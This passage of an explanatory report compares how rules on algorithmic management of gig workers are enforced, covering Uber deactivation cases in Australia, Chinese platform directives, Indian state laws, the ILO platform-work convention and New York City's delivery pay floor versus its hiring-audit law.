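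A single member of the tribunal ruled against Ayyub in January 2026. On 10 April a bench of three overturned that decision, ordered Uber Eats to reopen his account and found that he should receive lost pay. It held that the Code obliges a platform to weigh the relevant factors, and that only a person can do this. People had reviewed his case, but Uber had not let them consider what he said. The bench also criticised the secret method, the use of ratings from before he knew the standard, the five-week delay, and a notice that failed to mention his right to help from a union.

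Two earlier decisions had accepted the 85% threshold as reasonable. The couriers in those cases had represented themselves, whereas Ayyub had the TWU and a barrister, who raised issues the tribunal had not considered before.

Under the ruling, Uber could keep ratings and automated warnings if it explained the method in advance and let reviewers consider a courier's explanation. Ayyub went nine months without his account before he won.

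### How many claims there have been, and how they ended

The tribunal does not appear to have published a total number of claims, but its case numbers suggest that it received more than one a day between April and December 2025. Hotak's two applications, on 9 and 24 April, were numbers 38 and 53, and an application from 30 December was number 384, according to the Fair Work Commission (2026). Some workers, like Hotak, applied twice.

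Far fewer claims have reached a ruling. Ittimani (2026), in *Deactivated Uber drivers allege reliance on automated system leads to unfair decision-making*, reported that "dozens" of drivers had claims by April and that Uber had won some. Many others probably settled or withdrew. In September, TWU (2025) described its efforts to get dozens of workers reactivated without a hearing, and accused Uber of settling cases to avoid scrutiny.

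Workers have won several of the published decisions. In *Sajid Saleem Warraich v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd Trading AS Uber* (2025), the Fair Work Commission ordered reactivation because Uber had not complied with the Code. Two drivers, Al Hussein and Khan, won reactivation and compensation for lost pay. Other claims, most of them summarised on the website FairWorkMate under titles such as *Application by the Applicant* (2026), show the limits of this protection.

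| What happened | Result |
|---|---|
| Uber closed an account over a failed background check and reopened it 67 days later | Lost pay |
| Uber kept a driver off the app for eight months, during which he also worked for its competitor Didi | Lost pay of A$10,609.53 |
| A driver worked for Didi, DoorDash and Dnata after Uber deactivated him | No lost pay, because he had earned enough elsewhere |
| Uber Eats deactivated a courier after three complaints about his driving | Claim dismissed, because Uber had complied with the Code |
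| Uber deactivated a driver five days before he reached six months | Claim dismissed |
| A courier applied 64 days late, citing a death in the family and poor mental health | Claim dismissed |

Two of these claims failed before the tribunal considered whether the deactivation was fair. New workers have no protection, and 21 days is a short time to file for someone still trying to resolve the problem with the platform, as the courier who filed late had been.

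Following the Code can also be enough for a deactivation to stand when passengers complain repeatedly. Uber sent a driver named Anwar a preliminary notice after four riders accused him of rude or aggressive behaviour, and it considered his reply before deactivating him. He lost at the tribunal and was refused permission to appeal. In November 2026 the Federal Court dismissed his challenge and ordered him to pay costs, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver's challenge to deactivation* (2026). The judge blamed his misconceptions about the law on the large language model he had used to prepare his submissions.

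### Uber's complaint about safety

Uber wants the government to change the law. Its main example is a driver whom the tribunal reinstated even though three passengers had complained within four months that he was speeding while using his phone (So, 2026, *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety*). Uber's records put him at 93 km/h in a 60 zone, 89 in a 40 zone and 92 in an 80 zone. The driver denied the allegations and pointed to a clean record over 6,000 trips.

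Commissioner Stephen Crawford found that Uber had not supplied enough raw data to support those speeds. The passengers did not testify, and Uber had told the driver too little about the complaints for him to answer them properly. Uber appealed, saying Crawford had ignored the risk of identifying passengers and played down the risk to the public.

Uber's concern about witnesses is reasonable. Few passengers will give evidence against a driver who may know where they live, and a rule that in practice required their evidence would make some dangerous drivers hard to remove. But Uber had its own records of the speeds. If it had produced the underlying location data, the case would have depended much less on the passengers, and the driver could have checked the figures.

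There is some evidence that Uber has changed its general practices as well as its decisions on individual accounts. TWU (2026) says the company now involves people more in its decisions and deactivates fewer workers. The union gives no figures and has an interest in advertising its victories, though it also has little reason to praise Uber. The number of deactivations per thousand drivers before and after the Ayyub ruling would show whether deactivations fell, but only the platforms have that data.

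### China's orders to the delivery platforms

China's rules started with a scandal over delivery times in 2020, when the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation into how delivery platforms' algorithms put riders under pressure. Ele.me, one of the two largest platforms, responded by adding a button that let customers offer to wait five more minutes. Critics saw this as shifting responsibility to the customer, according to The Next Web. A Carnegie Endowment case study (2022) describes how riders, journalists and academics then helped to shape part of China's regulation of recommendation algorithms, although the Communist Party decided what counted as a problem and how to solve it.

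That regulation took effect in March 2022. It requires platforms that manage work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that assign orders, calculate pay, set working time and impose penalties. Unlike Spain's right to information, it covers how the software affects riders as well as what they know about it. But "improve" is vague, and a rider would find it hard to prove that a platform had breached the requirement.

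Since late 2025 the authorities have returned to the subject every few months.

| Date | What the authorities did | How the platforms responded |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Published a recommended national standard for food delivery, including protections for riders | Meituan, JD and Taobao said they would apply it voluntarily |
| February 2026 | Issued labour guidance on disclosing the rules for orders, pay and algorithms | – |
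| April 2026 | Called for standard contracts and fair pay, with labour practices broadly standardised by 2027 | – |
| May 2026 | Ordered large platforms to tighten their algorithm rules | Meituan announced 13 measures |
| August 2026 | Held talks in Beijing with couriers, academics and lawmakers | Meituan, Taobao Flash Purchase and JD agreed to ease pressure on riders |

Much of this is guidance. Cheng (2025) reports that the December standard covered platform fees, aggressive sales tactics and "ghost kitchens" as well as riders. An expert quoted in China Services Info's *New labor rules to bolster consumption* said the February document was meant to encourage companies to find and defuse employment risks themselves. According to The Star's *China formalises labour rules for gig workers on online platforms* (2026), the April guidance came from the offices of the Party's Central Committee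 and the government, which gives it more political weight.

Meituan's 13 measures cover the transparency of its dispatch system, rules on overtime and order allocation, and safety, according to TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026). The company also promised to consult riders, academics and the public more widely. The August agreement followed a government push against cut-throat competition between the platforms, according to MLex's *China food-delivery giants ease algorithmic strain on riders amid regulatory push* (2026), which cites a statement from Beijing's market regulator.

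An agreement like this could reach far more people than a tribunal can. Meituan alone had 4.72 million active riders in 2020, and a change to its dispatch software could affect all of them, while the Australian tribunal reopens one account at a time. Regulators can also press the companies in private, without a rider's complaint.

It is much harder to establish whether the software changed. No independent study appears to have compared delivery times, penalties or hourly pay before and after the 2026 measures, and there seem to be no published fines for breaking the 2022 rule on workers. The couriers at the Beijing talks might know, but the public account of those talks came from the regulator. China permits no unions outside the official federation, so no organisation like the TWU can collect riders' records and publish its own findings. The repeated campaigns are also a reason for doubt,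 because the authorities were still asking platforms to ease the same pressure six years after the *Renwu* investigation.

Contracts may be no easier to check. The platforms first employed riders directly, then outsourced them, and later hired people on demand. A standard contract would help riders most if it also specified which company owes them their wages.

### What exists so far in Rajasthan and Karnataka

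In September 2023 Rajasthan became the first Indian state with a law for gig workers. The act set up a welfare board and a welfare fund and provided for the registration of workers. Its section list also includes a grievance procedure and penalties (Government of Rajasthan, *The Rajasthan Platform Based Gig Workers (Registration And Welfare) Act, 2023*, 2023). The act has no section on algorithms comparable to Karnataka's. There appears to be no public record of the board deciding a complaint.

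Karnataka went further in 2025 with its Platform Based Gig Workers (Social Security and Welfare) Act, which has separate sections on automated systems, termination, income security and fair contracts. Platforms must explain systems such as pricing and ratings in simple language and prevent them from discriminating by gender, caste or religion, according to Legality Simplified's *Karnataka Notifies Karnataka Platform Based Gig Workers (Social Security and Welfare) Act*. Contracts must acknowledge a worker's right to refuse tasks, as the law firm JSA (2025) points out. That right means little if the app sends fewer orders to riders who use it, and they would need the explanation of the software to find out whether it does.

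A platform must normally give written reasons and 14 days' notice before it ends someone's work. A courier in Bengaluru should therefore be able to keep earning for two weeks while she disputes the decision. Ayyub was able to keep earning for five weeks only because Uber was slow to tell him of its decision.

Most of the institutions now exist at least on paper:

- The state issued detailed rules in November 2025, according to Mondaq's *Karnataka Platform Based Gig Workers (Social Security and Welfare) Act 2025*. The South First's *Karnataka Platform Based Gig Workers Act 2025 rules notified* (2026) dates them to 31 March 2026, but an order in February already referred to them.
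- The government constituted the board on 27 January 2026, with the labour minister as president, as The Quint's *Karnataka notifies gig workers welfare board structure* reports.
- On 13 February it told platforms to start paying the welfare fee, which they calculate themselves and pay every quarter (The News Minute's *Karnataka directs gig platforms to pay mandatory welfare fee* sets out the schedule).

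The board must meet at least once every three months. A meeting needs at least half of the officials, half of the platforms' representatives and half of the workers' representatives, so either the platforms or the workers could prevent one by staying away.

Platforms must also give the board a database of their workers and report changes within seven days. This could give Karnataka a list of the people its law covers, which New York City never had for its own law. However, the board may use the data only to analyse social security benefits, so it probably could not use them to test whether an app's ratings disadvantage women or lower castes.

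The duty to explain algorithms is backed by weaker penalties than the duty to pay the fee. A platform that pays the fee late owes 12% interest, while one that fails to explain its ratings risks a fine of up to 5,000 rupees (less than US$60) for a first offence and 100,000 rupees for repeated ones. Draft rules from July 2025 included a way to request information about automated systems and to appeal, according to PRS Legislative Research's *State Legislative Brief*. No decision on such a request seems to have become public, but this may only be because the board is less than a year old and has yet to decide its first cases.

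### The International Labour Organization's convention

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted the first global treaty on platform work. According to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026), the treaty covers all digital labour platforms and all their workers, whether employed or self-employed, including those who work online.

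The International Labour Conference adopted the convention by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*. Employers have a quarter of the votes. Unless many of them were absent, most must have supported the text, since only 44 of the 450 delegates who took part did not vote for it.

The convention also covers pay, safety, social security and the correct classification of workers, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Its provisions on algorithmic management are binding, according to Bot Populi's *Can the New ILO Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy*. The draft from the 2025 conference would have made platforms tell workers about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them. It would also have entitled workers to a written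 explanation of serious decisions, such as deactivation, and a review by a person. Australia's Code and the EU's Directive already provide similar protections.

The ILO's gig economy convention binds only countries that ratify it, which must then put it into national law (Garcia, 2026, *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy*). No country appears to have ratified it by early December 2026. ILO conventions normally take effect a year after the second ratification, so even if two countries ratified this one in December 2026, it would not come into force until December 2027. The convention on violence at work, adopted in June 2019, took two years to come into force. Governments can still use the text before then, as Spain plans to do in its new platform law.

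## Why are some rules enforced and others not?

Authorities enforce some rules on algorithmic management strictly and others barely at all, often within the same country. New York City is the closest to a controlled comparison, because its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces both Local Law 144, the hiring audit law, and a minimum pay rate for app delivery workers. Both laws took effect in 2023, and the same two mayors have overseen them. In 2026 the department secured almost $137 million from delivery apps, mostly over pay, but there are no publicly known fines under the hiring law.

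### How the pay floor works

Delivery apps treat couriers as independent contractors, so the ordinary minimum wage does not protect them, and New York City set a separate rate. It started at $17.96 an hour in December 2023, after a state appeals court let the city enforce it over the apps' objections, according to the City of New York's *Mayor Adams Celebrates Win for Delivery Workers* (2023). The rate is now $22.13 an hour before tips and rises every April, according to the city's *Notice of Rights for NYC Restaurant Delivery Workers*.

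The rule counts two kinds of time. Trip time runs from accepting an order to delivering it, and on-call time is the wait for the next order while logged in. An app must normally pass two tests. It must pay each courier at least the hourly rate for trip time, and it must pay all its couriers together at least the hourly rate for trip time and on-call time combined. (Under certain conditions it can pay a higher rate for trip time alone.) Here is an invented week for an app with only two couriers:

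| | Trip hours | On-call hours | Minimum for trip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier A | 20 | 10 | $442.60 |
| Courier B | 10 | 15 | $221.30 |
| Both | 30 | 25 | $663.90 |

Together they worked 55 hours, so the app owes them at least $1,217.15. If it pays only $663.90, it passes the first test but fails the second by $553.25.

If the app does pay for waiting but counts only 15 of the 25 on-call hours, it owes $995.85 by its own calculation, and its books look correct once it pays that amount. The department counts all 55 hours and finds $221.30 missing. The delivery app DoorDash did something similar on a far larger scale, leaving certain on-call and trip time out of its calculation, according to Novaknown's *DoorDash Counted the Delivery, Not All the Work. NYC Sent the Bill* (2026).

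When an app pays too little per hour, the amount owed is easier to calculate. Streetsblog NYC's *The Mamdani Effect* describes a courier for HungryPanda, an app that specialises in Asian food, who averaged 43 hours a week at $7.84 an hour when the minimum was $17.96. HungryPanda owed the courier another $10.12 an hour, or about $435 a week.

The apps must send the department monthly reports, so it can repeat these calculations itself. In its first cases of 2026, the department compared the reports with couriers' own records and testimony, according to The Polis Project's *Mamdani Holds Food Delivery Apps Accountable, and Plans More for Consumer Protection* (2026).

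### What the city recovered in 2026

In January three apps agreed to pay $5.2 million, including penalties and damages. Uber Eats agreed to pay $3.15 million of this for 48,602 couriers, or about $65 each. The city considered Uber Eats "mostly compliant" because it had underpaid couriers only in weeks when a delivery was cancelled. HungryPanda had ignored the rate for the first five weeks and owed more than $1 million. Fantuan owed more than $400,000. The three companies also agreed to reinstate 10,000 couriers whom they had wrongly deactivated, as Bhat (2026) reports in The Nation.

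The DoorDash settlement followed in September. The company will pay $131.5 million, including more than $115 million to over 260,000 couriers and more than $16 million in penalties and costs. The investigation began when dozens of couriers reported late or missing pay, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers* (2026). The department then searched detailed pay data for other violations. Couriers whom DoorDash did not pay at all get the wage they were owed plus about 200% in compensation, so one owed $1,000 receives about $3,000.

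DoorDash admitted "we screwed up" but called the errors unintentional. It blamed many of them on software bugs and complicated deliveries, such as those that crossed the city boundary, according to ABC News' *DoorDash to pay $131M for underpaying delivery workers in New York City* (2026). It still disputes how the city counts time between deliveries but has agreed to use the city's method.

The average payment is about $442, but DoorDash estimates the median at roughly $48. Most couriers will get little, while some who lost a lot of pay could get more than $10,000. DoorDash must also change its software so that it cannot offer a delivery in the city without recording the courier's time as paid, and it must send the department monthly pay data for three years.

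The recoveries are small compared with the rule's effect on pay. The City of New York's *Mayor Mamdani Delivers More Than $100 Million for Delivery Workers Since January* (2026) puts couriers' hourly earnings, including tips, at $27.32, up from $10.48 in December 2023. The figures are the city's own, and an hourly average doesn't reflect lost accounts or reduced hours. But the increase is large enough that its direction is hard to doubt.

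Companies also found ways around the pay rule. Uber and DoorDash changed their checkout screens, which cut couriers' tips by $550 million, according to the City of New York's *Major Victory for NYC Delivery Workers* (2026). A law in force since 26 January 2026 requires apps to let customers tip at checkout, and tips have since doubled. The city could detect and measure the loss because the apps' records included tips.

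### Who can see a breach

One explanation for the difference between the two laws is that unpaid wages are easy to measure. The department can calculate what DoorDash owed each courier, but nobody can calculate what a rejected applicant lost because an employer never had its software audited. A city can also return unpaid wages to workers and announce the amount. A measurable loss makes enforcement easier, but it isn't essential. The Dutch authority fined Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers without human involvement, even though that harm can't be calculated from an hourly rate.

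Another explanation is that the hiring law depends on complaints from people who cannot see the breach. Complaints matter for pay too. In March, Commissioner Sam Levine announced a settlement over fast-food work schedules that began with one worker and led to payments for more than 800. He told reporters that an agency needs workers to complain, though people assume it can "look out in the world and identify violations" (City of New York, 2026).

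A courier can complain about a missing payment because she knows it has not arrived. She cannot check the second pay test, because it depends on the hours and pay of every courier on the app. Complaints opened the DoorDash case, but most of the money was found through data. The company's own breakdown, which does not fully match the city's total, attributes $12.3 million to late and missing payments and more than $83 million to how online time was counted.

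Job applicants seldom know that software scored them, so they seldom complain, and the department receives no hiring data that could make up for the missing complaints. Better complaint handling, which the department promised the state's auditors, would therefore improve enforcement of the hiring law only a little.

### Who decides whether the law applies

The pay rule covers any business that offers restaurant delivery services to other businesses. Delivery apps also need a city licence, so the department knows who they are. DoorDash could not have avoided the rule by arguing that its software only assists a manager. Under the hiring law, an employer can decide for itself that the law doesn't apply for that reason, without telling anyone.

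The DoorDash case complicates this explanation because the company did exploit a definition. It could not dispute that it was covered by the law, so it disputed which minutes counted. The city could still see the disputed minutes, decide how to count them and demand payment. An unclear definition seems to weaken enforcement most when the regulator also lacks the facts to apply its own interpretation.

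Glovo's arguments about definitions failed in both Spain and Italy, where inspectors and judges could establish how its riders got their work. It is much harder to check a warehouse's or bank's claim that it is exempt because a supervisor makes the decisions.

### Inspectors' numbers and skills

The department's new Research and Analytics Division helped lead the DoorDash investigation and is still hiring data scientists, according to *NYC Announces Historic $115M DoorDash Settlement for 260,000 Delivery Workers* (2026). The division and outside partners are developing software that will let couriers send their trip and earnings records directly to the department.

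The same department enforces both laws, so skills alone cannot explain the difference between them. Calculating an impact ratio is no harder than reconstructing the unpaid waiting time of 260,000 couriers. But employers don't send the department their hiring data, so its analysts can't calculate the ratios. In Italy, the data-protection authority solved a similar problem by having inspectors examine Foodinho's databases, but this took years for a single company.

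The number of companies to check matters more. Early in 2026 the department could find violations by examining records from five apps, whereas thousands of employers may use hiring software. Lorelei Salas, who used to run the department, told Streetsblog NYC that it has a very small staff for its workload, and that many companies "wait it out" unless enforcement is visible and continuous.

The department might narrow its search by starting with software vendors. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If that power covers hiring software, one subpoena to a large vendor could produce a list of customers, like the one a judge ordered Workday to hand over. The department would still have to find out how each customer used the tool.

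### What a penalty is worth to an offender

Economists who study deterrence multiply a penalty by the chance of having to pay it. Under the hiring law, an employer that uses an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe $1,500 × 365, or $547,500. If the city catches one offender in a thousand, the expected penalty is about $548. A company that considered only the expected penalty would not pay for an audit costing several thousand dollars.

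The table compares this with an app that withholds $1,000 from a courier and has to pay $3,000 if caught, as DoorDash did for missing payments.

| Chance of being caught | Expected cost of a year without an audit | Expected cost of withholding $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $548 | $3 |
| 1 in 100 | $5,475 | $30 |
| 1 in 3 | $182,500 | $1,000 |
| Certain | $547,500 | $3,000 |

The hiring law's maximum fine is fairly high. If an audit cost $10,000, to take an invented figure, a chance of being caught of just under 2% would be enough to make buying one worthwhile. Doubling the fine would have the same effect as doubling the number of offenders caught, but that number appears to be zero, so doubling either would change nothing. Until 2025 the department checked only employers that had published an audit, so the others' chance of being caught was probably below one in a thousand.

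The pay rule needs a much higher chance of detection. An app that withholds $1,000 comes out ahead unless the city catches it at least one time in three. An agency that relied only on couriers' complaints could not be confident of reaching that rate, so the monthly data are central to the rule.

Large penalties don't guarantee quick compliance. Glovo, for example, took a long time to comply after Spain fined it €79 million. But Spain's maximum fine of €7,500 for withholding information about algorithms would be too low to deter companies even if they were certain to be caught.

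Companies also comply for reasons the calculation leaves out, such as their lawyers' advice, the chance that customers might find out, or a belief that they should. The economist Winston Harrington pointed out in the 1980s that most American firms seemed to obey pollution rules although inspections were rare and fines small. For hiring audits, however, lawyers may advise against complying because of the risk of discrimination lawsuits.

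### What organised workers add

Los Deliveristas Unidos, a group of New York couriers, campaigned for the pay floor. Its parent organisation, the Workers Justice Project, helped couriers file the complaints against DoorDash and is now a partner in the monitoring software. Terri Gerstein, who enforced New York State's labour laws for nearly two decades, writes in Talking Points Memo's *What's Missing From Coverage of the Massive DoorDash Worker Settlement* (2026) that the department worked with the group from the start.

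Job applicants have nothing comparable, because they compete with one another, rarely meet, and stop being applicants once they find work. Researchers and civil-rights groups have partly filled the gap, but they can collect only information that employers publish.

Italy is the best evidence that strong unions can make up for weak penalties. The Transparency Decree's fines are small, yet unions won court orders under it because they could sue in their own name. Strong unions have not been enough in Spain, where the right to information about algorithms has produced few visible results. Unions can do much more with a right they can take to court quickly than when they first have to find out that there is something to ask about.

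### Politics, budgets and the kind of company

The obvious rival explanation for the 2026 recoveries is the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. He campaigned for workers, and DoorDash spent $1.4 million trying to stop his election (Bose and Hanzlik-Barend, 2026, *DoorDash Spent $1.4 Million Trying to Stop Mamdani From Becoming Mayor*). Two weeks into the year, Levine announced a "compliance blitz" on the delivery laws and warned DoorDash by name.

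Much of the work was done under the previous mayor, Eric Adams, though. Uber says the department notified it of the cancelled-delivery problem in August 2024. By April 2025 the pay rate had already brought couriers more than $700 million, according to the City of New York's *Mayor Adams Announces Full Minimum Pay Rate for App-Based Restaurant Delivery Workers* (2025). In June 2025 DoorDash, Grubhub and Uber Eats dropped their lawsuits against the city, as Insurance Journal's *DoorDash, Grubhub, Uber Eats Settle Wage Lawsuits Against New York City* (2025) reported. That removed another obstacle before the election.

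Seattle, the only other American city with a pay floor for these couriers, also got results without Mamdani. In August 2025 it announced a settlement of about $15 million with Uber Eats. Most of the money concerned a promotion in which, according to the City of Seattle (2025), Uber Eats paid workers less than it had offered them, but part came from the city's second investigation under its minimum-pay law.

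The change of mayor also affected both New York laws. The department had the same new commissioner, extra money and data division for both hiring audits and delivery pay, but only the pay rule has produced public cases. Politics can therefore better explain why the recoveries came in 2026 than why they came under only one law.

Politics still plays some part, because a mayor also chooses which laws to enforce first. The City of New York's *Mayor Mamdani Secures $9.3 Million for Workers* (2026) describes the administration's first 100 days, which included five major lawsuits and nearly 60,000 compliance warnings to businesses. None of the key actions it lists involves the hiring law. Couriers are a visible group with a claim to back pay, and a politician gains more by helping them than by getting web pages corrected. If the department brings a few hiring cases in 2027, that would suggest it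 had put the couriers first and left the hiring law for later.

The two laws also regulate different companies. HungryPanda and Fantuan are fairly young, and Fantuan entered the American market only in 2019. Fast-growing firms may break pay rules that established employers follow routinely. Khafagy (2026) reports in *Mayor Mamdani Announces Multimillion-Dollar Delivery Worker Wage Theft Settlement* that HungryPanda already had a record of violations, including a fine in Seattle in 2022. The employers in the Cornell study of hiring audits were mostly large organisations with legal departments that can argue carefully for an exemption. If the delivery apps commit more violations and have weaker legal defences, they would be easier targets even if the two laws were identical.

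Finally, officials have enforced minimum wages for generations and know how to calculate back pay, while hardly anyone had audited hiring software for a regulator before 2023. The gap in enforcement between the two laws could narrow as inspectors gain experience.

### The case for disclosure rules

Counting fines may understate the effect of disclosure rules, which can also supply evidence for lawsuits, give unions something to bargain with, and discourage companies from using tools they would be embarrassed to describe. Some New York employers stopped using hiring software rather than have it audited. Enforcement records don't capture such decisions, so nobody knows how common they were.

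Disclosure can also help regulators write stronger rules, as it did with New York's pay floor. In 2021 the city council ordered the department to study couriers' working conditions before setting a rate. The department obtained data from the apps and published its study in 2022. It used the companies' records to design the pay rule that it was enforcing when it later found the unpaid time at DoorDash. Monthly reporting is also a disclosure duty, but the reports go to an agency that can check the figures and demand payment.

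Research on disclosure in other fields suggests why it matters so much who receives the information. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared American disclosure laws. They concluded that these laws work when people get the information while making a decision and change what they do because of it, and when companies notice and respond. A letter grade in a restaurant window can meet these conditions, because diners see it before they sit down and can easily eat elsewhere.

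Even that example is now less certain. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post hygiene grades in 1998, and in 2003 the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20%. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalysed the case and found similar falls in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak before the county introduced the grades had made the later years look better.

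A Danish law on pay is closer to the workplace. Since 2006 it has required many firms with at least 35 employees to give staff pay figures for men and women, broken down by type of job. Morten Bennedsen and colleagues reported in 2022 that the gap between men's and women's pay shrank by about two percentage points in the firms covered, compared with similar firms below the threshold, mainly because men's pay grew more slowly. The law changed how employers treated workers, though perhaps not in the way campaigners had hoped.

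New York's hiring audits differ from the Danish figures in almost every way that seems to matter. Danish employees see figures for their own employer and for comparable jobs, and they are still there the next year to ask what has changed. A New York applicant may not find an audit, and if she does, it may average results across many employers and unrelated jobs. She can't easily turn down a job because of a low impact ratio, and an employer with hundreds of applicants for each vacancy will hardly notice if she does.

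This suggests that the city should have the hiring data sent to someone who can use it. Employers could file the selection rates for each job with the department, as the apps file their pay records. They would object to handing over figures that might support a discrimination case, and the department would need staff to read them. The council would probably also have to change the law.
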